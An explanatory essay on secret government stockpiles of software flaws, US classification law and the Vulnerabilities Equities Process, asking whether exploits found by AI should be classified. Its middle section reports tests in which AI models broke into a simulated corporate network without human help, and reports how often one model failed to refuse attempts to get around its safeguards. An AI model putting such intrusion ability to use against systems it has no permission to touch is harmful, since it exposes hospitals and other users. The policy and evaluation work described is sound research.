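# Secret stockpiles of software vulnerabilities, and whether exploits found by AI should be classified

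## What a zero-day is and why its secrecy is disputed

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to break in and that the product's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. Intelligence agencies, armed forces, police and criminals use zero-days to get into computers and phones. Some governments keep a stockpile of undisclosed zero-days for their own use and classify it, which legally limits the knowledge to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. Critics object that keeping a flaw secret also leaves it open in the products that the government's own hospitals, banks and citizens use. In 2026, AI systems, mostly controlled by private companies, began to find such flaws in large numbers, which raises the question of whether anyone should classify what they find.

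The Washington Times (2017) explains the name "zero-day" as the number of days the maker has had to write a fix. TechTarget, in *zero-day vulnerability*, traces it further back, to copies of new programs that hackers stole from a developer before release. The economist Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts as zero-days only flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public. That definition would exclude an unused flaw in a government stockpile, so the broader definition above suits this subject better.

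### One flaw from discovery to installed fix

Suppose a company called Marlow Systems sells a program that hospitals and law firms use to send large files. The program accepts one kind of malformed request that it should reject, and anyone who sends one can take control of the server. This weakness, called a vulnerability or flaw, has been in the code for eleven years, and nobody has noticed it.

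On 2 March a freelance researcher, Ines, notices the flaw. To confirm it is real, she writes a short program that triggers it on her own machine. This program is an exploit. She now has a finding, meaning knowledge of the flaw, and hers includes a working exploit and a rough idea of how to repair the flaw.

She reports it privately to Marlow, the vendor, on 5 March, and says she will publish on 3 June whether or not a fix is ready. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or after a set period, commonly 90 days. Finders set a deadline because a vendor without one can leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, uses the older name "responsible disclosure" and calls the practice hard-won. Many large vendors also pay for valid reports through schemes called bug bounties. By Mosk's count, about 7,200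 outside people and teams earned credit for at least one flaw in 2024.

Marlow's engineers run the exploit, find the faulty lines, check the rest of the program for the same mistake and write a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. On 12 May they release the patch with a public notice. The flaw receives an identifier in an international catalogue, and security staff now call it an n-day, a flaw that has been public for some number of days.

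The hospitals are still exposed. One installs the patch that night. Another waits for a weekend because it has to restart the server. A third has lost track of the server and doesn't install the patch until September. Public statistics mostly stop at 12 May. Mosk points out that a record of the vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

### The same knowledge serves both sides

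Marlow needs to know which request the program mishandles, where in the code the mistake lies and what happens next, and a burglar would need the same information. If Ines made her report too vague to help a burglar, Marlow could not write the fix from it. She can leave out the working exploit, since a good description may be enough, but then the engineers have a harder time confirming the flaw and checking that their patch closes it.

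Tools for finding flaws are also useful to both attackers and defenders, and an AI model cannot check a user's intentions before it answers. Eric Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, raised this dual use as an objection to regulating AI models by their output, since a rule against tools that help a hacker find a vulnerability would also forbid the tools that defenders use to find it first.

Even the patch can help attackers, because anyone who downloads it can compare the new version with the old one and use the changed lines to find the mistake. Marlow can't send the patch to thousands of hospitals and also keep it from attackers. So the hospital that waits until September to install it is probably in more danger in June than it was in February, when perhaps only the flaw's author could have stumbled on it.

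Mosk cites research by Bilge and Dumitras which found that attacks on a flaw could rise by several orders of magnitude after its publication. But most published flaws attract no known attack. Before a group of large US technology firms gained early access to a new AI model in 2026, attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the firms' disclosed flaws within a month. Mosk also cites figures for flaws that attackers find first, which stay unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone detects an attack. The gap between the median and the mean implies that some flaws stay unpatched for much longer than a month.

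The rise in attacks after publication is not in itself a reason to keep flaws secret. Secrecy keeps a flaw from people who have not found it, but it leaves a hospital with no patch to install against those who have. Publishing the flaw with a fix may lead to more attacks, but the hospital can end the danger by installing the fix. Which of the two is worse depends on how likely it is that someone else has already found the flaw, and on how quickly users install patches.

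The two sides disagree about speed. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The Marlow case shows one reason this is plausible. An attacker loses little if a tool crashes a server, but a hospital that installs an untested patch may lose its own systems.

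### Why governments keep some flaws, and what classifying them does

If Ines instead sells her finding to an intelligence agency on 5 March, the agency can use the exploit to read the files of a foreign ministry that it knows runs Marlow's program. It can keep doing so for years because Marlow never learns of the flaw and so never patches it.

The US government has described this choice openly. In November 2017 the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which agencies use to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw. According to the accompanying fact sheet, quoted in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017), the alternative to telling the vendor is to keep the flaw for "operational or intelligence gathering purposes". The Washington Times reported that federal authorities had used zero-days in law enforcement cases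 as well as national security ones.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some vulnerabilities secret. He described the targets as "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). The argument is stronger when the target is careful and no informant or ordinary wiretap will reach it than when the flaw is in a program that the target hardly uses and half the country's hospitals depend on. The policy's restriction on disclosure is also temporary, at least on paper, according to *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, by the law firm Balch & Bingham.

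Classification turns the agency's preference for silence into a legal duty. If officials mark the finding Secret, the US level for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security, an employee who tells Marlow without authority may commit a crime. The engineers best able to repair the program are therefore not allowed to know about the flaw. Foreign agencies and criminal groups aren't bound by the marking. If one of them finds the flaw independently, it can use it at once against the same hospitals, and the agency may never know. Classified information can also leak. The Washington Times noted that the charter appeared amid concern about hoarding, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools that others then used in large attacks.

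### What AI systems can find as of December 2026

These practices were settled, though disputed, when finding a good zero-day took a skilled person weeks or months. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence of how far that has changed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

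AISI tested three models from OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools and ran experiments to find a way in, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that simulated a small and weakly defended network.

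The conditions favoured the models in some respects. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was watching the network and responding, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI still calls the result a floor for what the models can do, since passing one test does not reveal their upper limit.

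Any conclusion about stockpiles should also allow for the fact that success on the range is not a count of zero-days. AISI's summary of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the aim as discovering and exploiting an "attack path", which can run through badly set permissions as well as unknown flaws in products. On product flaws, the testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged a 100% success rate on its short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a variety of targets.

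Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have closed off the usual ways in. AISI says its own result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for that rating if it can either develop working zero-day exploits, without human help, in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. Thesis9 reports that AISI's result bears on the second criterion. Both findings can be true, because the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed measure. Together they suggest that these models can reliably get through a well-configured network that nobody is guarding and can find serious flaws in many products, but that the best-protected systems withstood them in at least one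 careful test.

Vendors' updates show the effect on the number of flaws being found. In November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used free operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not then seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On that evidence, AI-assisted attacks have so far more typically exploited known flaws than zero-days.

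### Three questions that people run together

"Exploits found by AI should be classified" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often fails for the others.

*Should governments classify what they themselves find with AI?* In this case, an agency uses a model to find a flaw in a product and keeps the result. The information belongs to the government from the start, just as if an employee had found the flaw by hand. AI changes the stakes more than the legal position. If the agency's model found the flaw in an afternoon, someone with a similar model may find it too, so the secret may be worth less than an older one that took a team months to uncover. The question is already a practical one because the US National Security Agency is using Mythos, according to Rostoum's article for CEPA.

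*Should governments classify private findings?* Doing so would put the state between the vendor and the finder, whether a company or a person like Ines. A thousand kernel flaws in a month would require a thousand decisions about code maintained by volunteers in many countries, few of whom have the clearance to discuss it in secret. Rostoum observes that the power to decide whom to tell, and when, has meanwhile passed to private AI companies, and likens Anthropic's conduct to a regulator's. People uncomfortable with that need not favor classification. A duty to report findings to a government body, for instance, would inform officials without forbidding the finder to tell the vendor.

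One question is whether private holders should adopt similar handling without any law, by vetting the people who get access, sharing details only with those who need them, and storing findings securely. Companies already do some of this for the models themselves. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security requests only to approved users, with monitoring. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still does not refuse roughly one in twelve.

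Careful handling by a few companies also becomes less useful as others gain the same ability. In tests that AISI ran in 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. The Decoder reports that the gap has since narrowed to about four months, although AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the jumps of spring 2026. A company can still protect its own unpatched findings from theft, but it cannot stop other people from finding the same flaws.

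A company has good reason to lock up an exploit to prevent theft, but it can do that and still send the details to the vendor, so the danger of theft is a poor reason to classify the exploit. Espionage may justify an agency in keeping a flaw secret, but an AI company that does no spying has no such reason of its own. The strongest argument against classifying Ines's finding is that Marlow's engineers have to see it. That argument doesn't apply to a private need-to-know list, because the engineers would be the first people on it.

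## Whether a finding can lawfully be classified Secret

When Ines first notices the flaw in Marlow's program, no US official can classify what she knows, however dangerous it is. US classification covers only the government's own information, and she found the flaw by herself on her own machine. If she sells the finding to an intelligence agency, the agency can classify it the same day. Whether officials may classify an AI finding therefore depends first on who owns or controls it, and only then on how much harm it could do.

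The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still sets the rules. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), he confirmed that the order defines the rules for all three levels. A president could replace it without Congress, as Obama replaced the orders before it. Lauren Harper objects to this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), noting that executive orders govern the system almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. A new order could widen the categories or lengthen the time limits. It could not silence Ines without a statute or her own agreement, because an executive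 order alone binds only the executive branch, not private people.

### The four conditions

Section 1.1 of the order sets four conditions, and a finding has to meet all of them.

The person deciding must be an original classification authority, an official with written power to classify information that isn't already classified. Few people hold this power, and they rarely use it. By Harper's figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions in 2017, the last year with published counts, against 49 million derivative ones. In a derivative decision, an employee carries over a marking from an existing document or applies a classification guide, which is a list, approved by an original authority, of what to classify and at what level. An analyst with a new exploit will therefore usually look for the line in a guide that covers it. If that line was written when people found exploits by hand,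 it can lead to thousands of machine-made findings being classified without anyone having considered whether each one should be.

The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the US government. The order's definition of "information" repeats this limit, so the order does not cover purely private knowledge. It does not define "control", which leaves some room for argument. If a company sends a report to an agency, the agency could presumably classify its copy, and it could certainly classify its own notes on whom it might use the flaw against. But it is hard to see how this would make the company's own copy classified.

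The third condition is that the information fits one of eight categories in section 1.4. Category 1.4(a) covers military plans, weapons systems and operations, which includes an exploit that a military command has built into a plan of attack. Category 1.4(g) covers vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructures "relating to the national security", which the order defines as national defense or foreign relations. A flaw in a program that hospitals use to send files therefore qualifies only if some other fact connects it to defense or foreign relations, for instance that a naval base depends on the same program. Intelligence agencies can rely on 1.4(c), which covers intelligence activities, sources and methods.

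Finally, the official must determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The classification level depends on the severity of the expected damage. Confidential requires damage, Secret requires serious damage, and Top Secret requires exceptionally grave damage. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) gives the disclosure of significant military plans or intelligence operations as examples for Secret, and the exposure of sensitive intelligence sources, the catastrophic loss of a capability, or loss of life as examples for Top Secret. By this standard, an exploit seems to be Secret if publishing it would end an agency's access to one ministry, and Top Secret if publishing it would ruin a whole collection program. The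 official need not write down the damage when making the decision, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *32 C.F.R. Part 2001*, must be able to support the decision in writing if someone later challenges it.

All of this concerns the harm that disclosure would cause. The four conditions don't require the official to consider the harm of secrecy, such as hospitals staying open to attack because Marlow never hears of the flaw. Section 3.1(d) lets an agency head release properly classified information when the public interest outweighs the damage, but only in exceptional cases and at their discretion. Officials normally weigh the two harms in a separate procedure, the VEP.

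The order also requires officials to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level. If officials applied this rule honestly, many AI findings would stay unclassified, because many will be minor flaws of no obvious use to a spy. But nobody can enforce the rule in court, because the order expressly creates no rights that a judge could review. People with authorized access can challenge a marking internally, but Marlow can't, because it doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

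### Forbidden reasons and time limits

Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or organization embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. So an agency may not mark the flaw Secret as a favor to Marlow, or to keep one AI company's findings from a rival. These bans depend on motive, which is hard to prove when an official can also point to a genuine operation. The section also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That probably protects a paper on how language models find programming errors, but not a list of the errors a model found in missile software.

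An official who classifies a finding must set a date or an event that ends the classification. If the official can't settle on an earlier one, the default is 10 years, which the official may extend to 25. No classification may be indefinite, though agencies can seek exemptions beyond 25 years for intelligence methods still in use and for current vulnerabilities in systems relating to national security. For software, an event such as the vendor releasing a fix makes more sense than a date, because secrecy has little benefit after about that point.

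A leak does not automatically end classification, even when the leaked information is identical to what is classified. This rule does not cover a stranger's independent discovery, because the stranger has disclosed nothing classified. The general duty in section 3.1 then applies. Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification, but someone still has to notice the discovery and act on it.

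### The levels at which agencies hold exploits

"Secret" is too low a classification for the exploits that matter most, although proposals to use it tend to assume it is the level governments use. The best public evidence is the NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010), a leaked document from the unit that broke into foreign computers to collect intelligence. The Department of Defense's *Information Operations (IO) Security Classification Guidance* (2005), which the department released under the Freedom of Information Act, covers the military side.

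| Information | Level | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the NSA breaks into computers for foreign intelligence | Unclassified | NSA, 2010 |
| Technical details of a publicly known flaw that the NSA exploits | Unclassified, for official use only | NSA, 2010 |
| Purpose and capabilities of a tool for remote break-ins | At least Secret, with intelligence controls | NSA, 2010 |
| Technical details of a non-public flaw that the NSA exploits | Top Secret, with intelligence controls | NSA, 2010 |
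| A military network attack capability, with its technique or target identified | At least Secret | Department of Defense, 2005 |
| Details of the capability to attack a specific type of system in a specific country | Top Secret, compartmented | Department of Defense, 2005 |
| A non-public flaw in a commercial product, treated as a weakness to defend against | At minimum unclassified, for official use only | Department of Defense, 2005 |

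Access to "compartmented" information requires admission to the particular program as well as a Top Secret clearance. The NSA guide allows such compartments for some tools, and it sets the classification period for non-public flaws at 25 years. A document in The Intercept's *National Initiative Protection Program Sentry Eagle* describes a compartmented program for the core secrets of US computer network operations, including the most sensitive aspects of relationships with US and foreign companies. An agency may therefore guard a company's cooperation as tightly as the exploit. Broad facts are often unclassified. For example, a second leaked guide, from the NSA (2013), leaves unclassified the fact that the agency exploits unintended weaknesses in commercial encryption products, provided that the weakness and the product are not identified.

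These guides are old, and agencies may have changed some of the rules since, but they still show that the government's use of a flaw raises its classification level. Non-public details of a flaw in a commercial product can be unclassified for a defender and Top Secret for an operator, though the technical content may be the same. An AI finding that no agency uses lacks the feature that puts exploits at the top of these tables.

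### What Secret handling does to the people who fix software

To see Secret information, a person needs a clearance, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The Department of Defense manual *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012, amended January 2025) requires the department to keep the signed agreement for 50 years. Staff must store the material under approved controls, and they work on it over SIPRNet, a network separate from the ordinary internet. An outside company needs government approval to hold classified material on its premises, and foreign ownership makes that approval harder to get.

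The less obvious obstacle is need to know, which the Obama administration's order defines as needing the information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Repairing Marlow's product is private business, so even an engineer with a clearance would have no need to know until an official decided that the repair assisted the government.

Suppose the official does classify the flaw, and two cleared engineers at Marlow write a patch in an approved room. The patch reveals the flaw, and under the order, classified information remains classified when it is put into a new form, so Marlow arguably cannot ship the patch to its customers until the government declassifies the flaw. The practical solution is for the agency to declassify the flaw before it calls Marlow, and to keep secret only how it found the flaw and what it did with it. This is consistent with Section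 1.6, under which officials should put the classified part in a separate addendum where they can.

A foreign firm is in a worse position. The order allows sharing with foreign governments, but a company in Munich would normally have to go through its own government and whatever security agreement that government has with the United States. The scheme hardly works at all for an unpaid open-source maintainer, who has no employer to sponsor a clearance, may live anywhere, and reviews code with strangers on public mailing lists.

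The order allows an agency head to respond to an imminent threat to life, or to defend the homeland, by authorizing disclosure of classified information to people who would not otherwise be eligible. The agency must keep the number of recipients and the amount of information small, and the information stays classified even after the recipient uses it. An agency could use this provision to warn Marlow while criminals were shutting down hospitals, but it is not a way to handle hundreds of flaws before anyone has attacked.

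### Four cases

An NSA analyst who finds a flaw with an AI model is in the same legal position as one who finds it by hand. The government owns the finding because it produced it, and if the agency uses the flaw against a foreign target, the technical details are Top Secret under the 2010 guide. Unused findings are harder to classify, because the guide covers only non-public flaws that the agency exploits, and a model may turn up hundreds that it never will. The Pentagon manual forbids staff to classify from memory or by "general rules" about broad classes of information. If no guide covers a finding, the analyst must ask an original classification authority, who has 30 days to answer. Many such findings should fail the test for classification, either because nobody can describe the damage that disclosure would cause or because there is too much doubt about the need to classify them.

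A laboratory working under a government contract produces findings "for" the government, so officials can classify those as well, though the laboratory's staff cannot. Under section 1.3(e), a contractor who believes that a new finding needs classification must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide. The laboratory cannot tell the vendor during that time, which is a third of the usual 90-day disclosure period. The wait could be longer, because section 1.3(e) sets no penalty for a late answer. ISOO's figures give some reason to expect delays. More than half of the 1,200-odd appeals waiting before the government's classification appeals panel are there because agencies missed deadlines for responding to requests. Those requests are for declassification, but many of the same agencies would have to judge AI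 findings.

The contract has to cover the work that produced the finding. If the army pays a laboratory to test a logistics system, flaws in that system fall under the contract. If the laboratory's model finds a flaw in a web browser on the laboratory's own budget, the contract probably doesn't cover it. A sensible contract would specify in advance which findings it covers, and who may report a flaw in a commercial component that is also used outside the army.

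A laboratory acting alone is in Ines's position. Under the Department of Defense's manual, officials may not classify the results of independent research done without access to related classified information unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the owner asks for classification. A researcher who believes such a result needs protection must safeguard it and submit it for a decision. If the researcher then refuses to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no interest in the result, it stays unclassified. The manual binds the Pentagon and its agencies, including the NSA. Because its rule is consistent with the ownership condition in the order, other agencies would struggle to justify a different answer.

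Two lawful routes remain, and both require the laboratory's consent. It can sell the finding, or it can ask the government to classify it while keeping ownership. Few laboratories that want flaws fixed would choose either, since both can leave the vendor unaware of the flaw. Contact with the government does not by itself change the legal result. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers to share certain new models voluntarily with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Sharing a model does not obviously give the government ownership of what the developer finds with another copy. The exception for prior access poses a greater risk, because a laboratory whose staff have seen classified material about a particular flaw can no longer claim that it found the flaw independently,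 even if a model produced the finding unprompted.

A large collection of findings that are harmless one by one can sometimes be classified. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that the items don't reveal separately. A list of four hundred minor flaws in four hundred unrelated products doesn't qualify on size alone, because it reveals nothing that the flaws don't reveal separately. But suppose that six of them are on one naval supply network, and that an attacker who used them in order could get from a public web page to the fuel records. The order of the steps is new information, and it could well be Secret.

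The Pentagon's 2005 guidance makes a similar distinction. Public information about flaws in commercial products should stay unclassified, but officials should consider classifying a list of the flaws that expose a particular organization or network. AI makes this rule more important because models are good at combining small weaknesses into an attack path, as the Astra models did on AISI's test range. The ownership condition still applies, so the government cannot classify a collection that a private laboratory owns. Even when the government owns the collection, each flaw in it stays unclassified, and the finder can report all six to their vendors without mentioning the naval network.

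### Laws that reach private information

The executive order does not cover private findings, so a government would need a statute to restrict them. Three existing statutes restrict information that private people create themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes furthest. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. People call this information "born secret" because it is restricted no matter who came up with it, even if no official has marked it. The executive order leaves Restricted Data entirely to this act. A finding could be Restricted Data if it revealed how a warhead's firing system works, or perhaps how an enrichment plant runs its centrifuges. A flaw in a general-purpose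 industrial controller is not data about producing enriched uranium, even if enrichment plants can buy the same controller.

Congress could write a similar law for exploits, but the analogy with the bomb is poor. Everyone who runs Marlow's program needs its flaw repaired, while hardly anyone outside government needs a warhead design. If exploits were born secret and the law didn't exempt reports to vendors, Ines would commit an offense by writing her report, and Marlow's engineers might commit another by reading it. With such an exemption, the law would mostly restrict sale and publication, making it much less like the Atomic Energy Act.

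Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret and can withhold the patent, even when it has no property interest in the invention. Orders last up to a year, and officials can renew them. In 1978 the government imposed an order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it within months after protests. Under the Pentagon manual, staff classify a patent application subject to such an order only if its contents independently warrant classification, and otherwise handle it as controlled but unclassified. The act has little effect on exploits, because the process begins with a patent application and nobody patents a flaw in someone else's product. A laboratory might seek a patent on a new method for finding flaws, but if it feared an order, it could keep the method as a trade secret instead.

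Export controls come closest to covering ordinary security work, and the Pentagon manual suggests them as an alternative when officials can't classify a private result. The Commerce Department's regulations cover tools made to generate, deliver or command "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export, which matters to AI laboratories with international staff. In 2015 the department proposed a version of these rules without an adequate exemption for defenders. Security companies objected so strongly that the United States went back to renegotiate the international agreement behind it.

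The rules that took effect in March 2022 exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analyzing it with them. Ines can thus explain her exploit to Marlow's developers in Poland without a license, but she might need one to teach a foreign ministry how to build a similar exploit. The regulations generally don't cover information she publishes to everyone. Export law can therefore slow a private sale abroad, but it is a weak tool for secrecy. To make it a strong one, the department would have to remove the exemption, and foreign vendors and maintainers would be the first to lose access.

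Any broader law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, under which courts are very reluctant to let the government stop speech before it happens. The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive*. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine The Progressive from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although Morland had used public sources and interviews and no classified documents. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions, and on the danger of nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar material, and no appeals court decided it. The precedent is therefore a single trial court's preliminary order, under a statute that has no equivalent for software. The injunction no longer served its purpose once somebody else had published, and that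 is likely to happen sooner with a software flaw that any capable model can find again.

*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* supports the opposite conclusion. As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export license for the source code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the license rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and gave applicants no adequate recourse to a judge. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside, and the government relaxed the rules before a new decision came. The panel's reasoning is therefore influential but not binding.

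An exploit is a harder case than Bernstein's program because its code does damage when someone runs it. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films, because the order targeted what the program did. A law against publishing working exploits might survive on the same reasoning, particularly if it set short deadlines and gave the finder quick access to a judge. Ines's written description of the flaw, sent privately to Marlow, is much closer to ordinary speech. To stop that letter, the government would have to persuade a court that telling the people who can repair the program is dangerous.

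## How the US government decides to keep or disclose a flaw

If a US agency finds the flaw in Marlow's program, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell Marlow. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The NSA has one if it can use the flaw to spy, and the Treasury has one if banks run the program. The public rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), known as the charter.

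The first version of the charter dates from February 2010, and for four years the government classified even the existence of the process. Officials revealed it in 2014 to defend themselves over Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a software library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News had reported that the NSA knew about Heartbleed for at least two years and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, denied the report and cited the VEP as proof that the government leaned toward disclosure. But agencies had not followed the process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said the NSA had internally reviewed the flaws it held without bringing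 them to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy.

The government released the 2010 charter in 2016 because of a lawsuit and replaced it in November 2017, after the NSA lost control of EternalBlue and other exploits. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the government published the new rules partly because of allegations that attackers had used flaws it withheld. Under the 2017 charter, NSC staff coordinate the process, and agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

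### Which flaws enter the process

Agencies must submit a flaw if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw is "newly discovered" if the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, though agencies may also submit flaws it learned of earlier. A flaw is "publicly known" if anyone can read about it or if the vendor is aware of it.

Suppose Ines reports her flaw to Marlow on 5 March and an NSA analyst finds the same flaw on 10 March. Under the charter's definition, the flaw is already publicly known, even though no hospital has heard of it and Marlow will not release the patch until 12 May. The NSA need not submit it, and could use it for nine weeks without any other agency having a say. Presumably this is because the process exists to decide whether to tell the vendor, and Marlow already knows, but that does not make the hospitals any safer.

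The charter binds all federal agencies and their contractors, including the armed forces. It applies to commercial products, open-source software, industrial control systems and software the government wrote for itself. A flaw found privately, like Ines's, stays outside the process unless the government obtains it.

Agencies do not submit weaknesses that don't count as vulnerabilities, such as badly configured devices, misuse of a product's ordinary features or engineering tools, and devices that lack security features by design. This matters for AI findings because the attack paths on AISI's test range could run through badly set permissions as well as product flaws. If an agency's model broke into a network entirely through such settings, the agency would have nothing to submit, even if many other networks had the same settings.

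### From submission to decision

If the NSA analyst finds the flaw before Ines does, it goes through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it | Agency that found it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the participating agencies | Executive secretariat | One business day after acknowledging the submission |
| Claim a stake, and agree or object | Other agencies | Five business days |
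| Hold talks if an agency objects | Submitting agency's experts, the objectors and the secretariat | Seven business days |
| Decide by consensus, or otherwise by vote | Equities Review Board | None; the board meets monthly, or sooner if needed |
| Give notice of an appeal | Any agency that claimed a stake | Five business days after the preliminary decision |
| Settle the appeal | NSC | None |
| Tell the vendor, if the decision is to disclose | Submitting agency, or another it chooses | Seven business days where possible |
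| Reassess the flaw, if the decision is to restrict | Equities Review Board | Every year |

In a disputed case that ends in disclosure, the fixed limits add up to 25 business days. The real delay could be much longer, because the charter sets no firm limit on how long an agency takes to submit a flaw, how long the board takes to decide, or how long an appeal lasts. An appeal also suspends disclosure, so an agency that wants to keep using the flaw can gain time by appealing even if it expects to lose. The charter's public text doesn't prohibit using the flaw in the meantime.

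The board has representatives from ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command belong to the defense delegation. The charter does not state what majority a vote requires.

The Department of Health and Human Services is not on the list, which is a problem for Marlow's hospitals. Other agencies may take part if they can show a stake in a particular flaw, but the secretariat notifies only the agencies on the list. Unless one of those agencies brings in the health department, Homeland Security will probably have to argue for the hospitals.

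If the board chooses disclosure, the submitting agency tells Marlow about the flaw and sends the secretariat a copy of what it disclosed. The agency should then follow up so the board can judge whether Marlow's response is good enough. If Marlow ignores the report or acts too slowly given the risk, the government may take other steps to protect users.

If the board restricts the flaw, it reviews that decision each year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. An agency that discovers attackers using a restricted flaw must report it immediately, and discussions must begin by the next business day. This safeguard depends on somebody noticing the attack. An intruder with a good zero-day may leave few traces, and Marlow's engineers, who would be best able to recognize the signs, don't know what to look for.

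### What the agencies weigh

Annex B of the charter lists the considerations as questions in four groups, with no weights and no formula for combining them. The longest group concerns defense:

- *Threat.* How widely do people use the product, how many versions have the flaw, and would attackers be likely to exploit it if they knew?
- *The flaw itself.* What access does an attacker need, can the flaw do harm without help from another one, and how likely are others to find it?
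- *Impact.* How much do users depend on the product's security, what would an attacker gain, and will enough users install a patch to offset what it teaches attackers?
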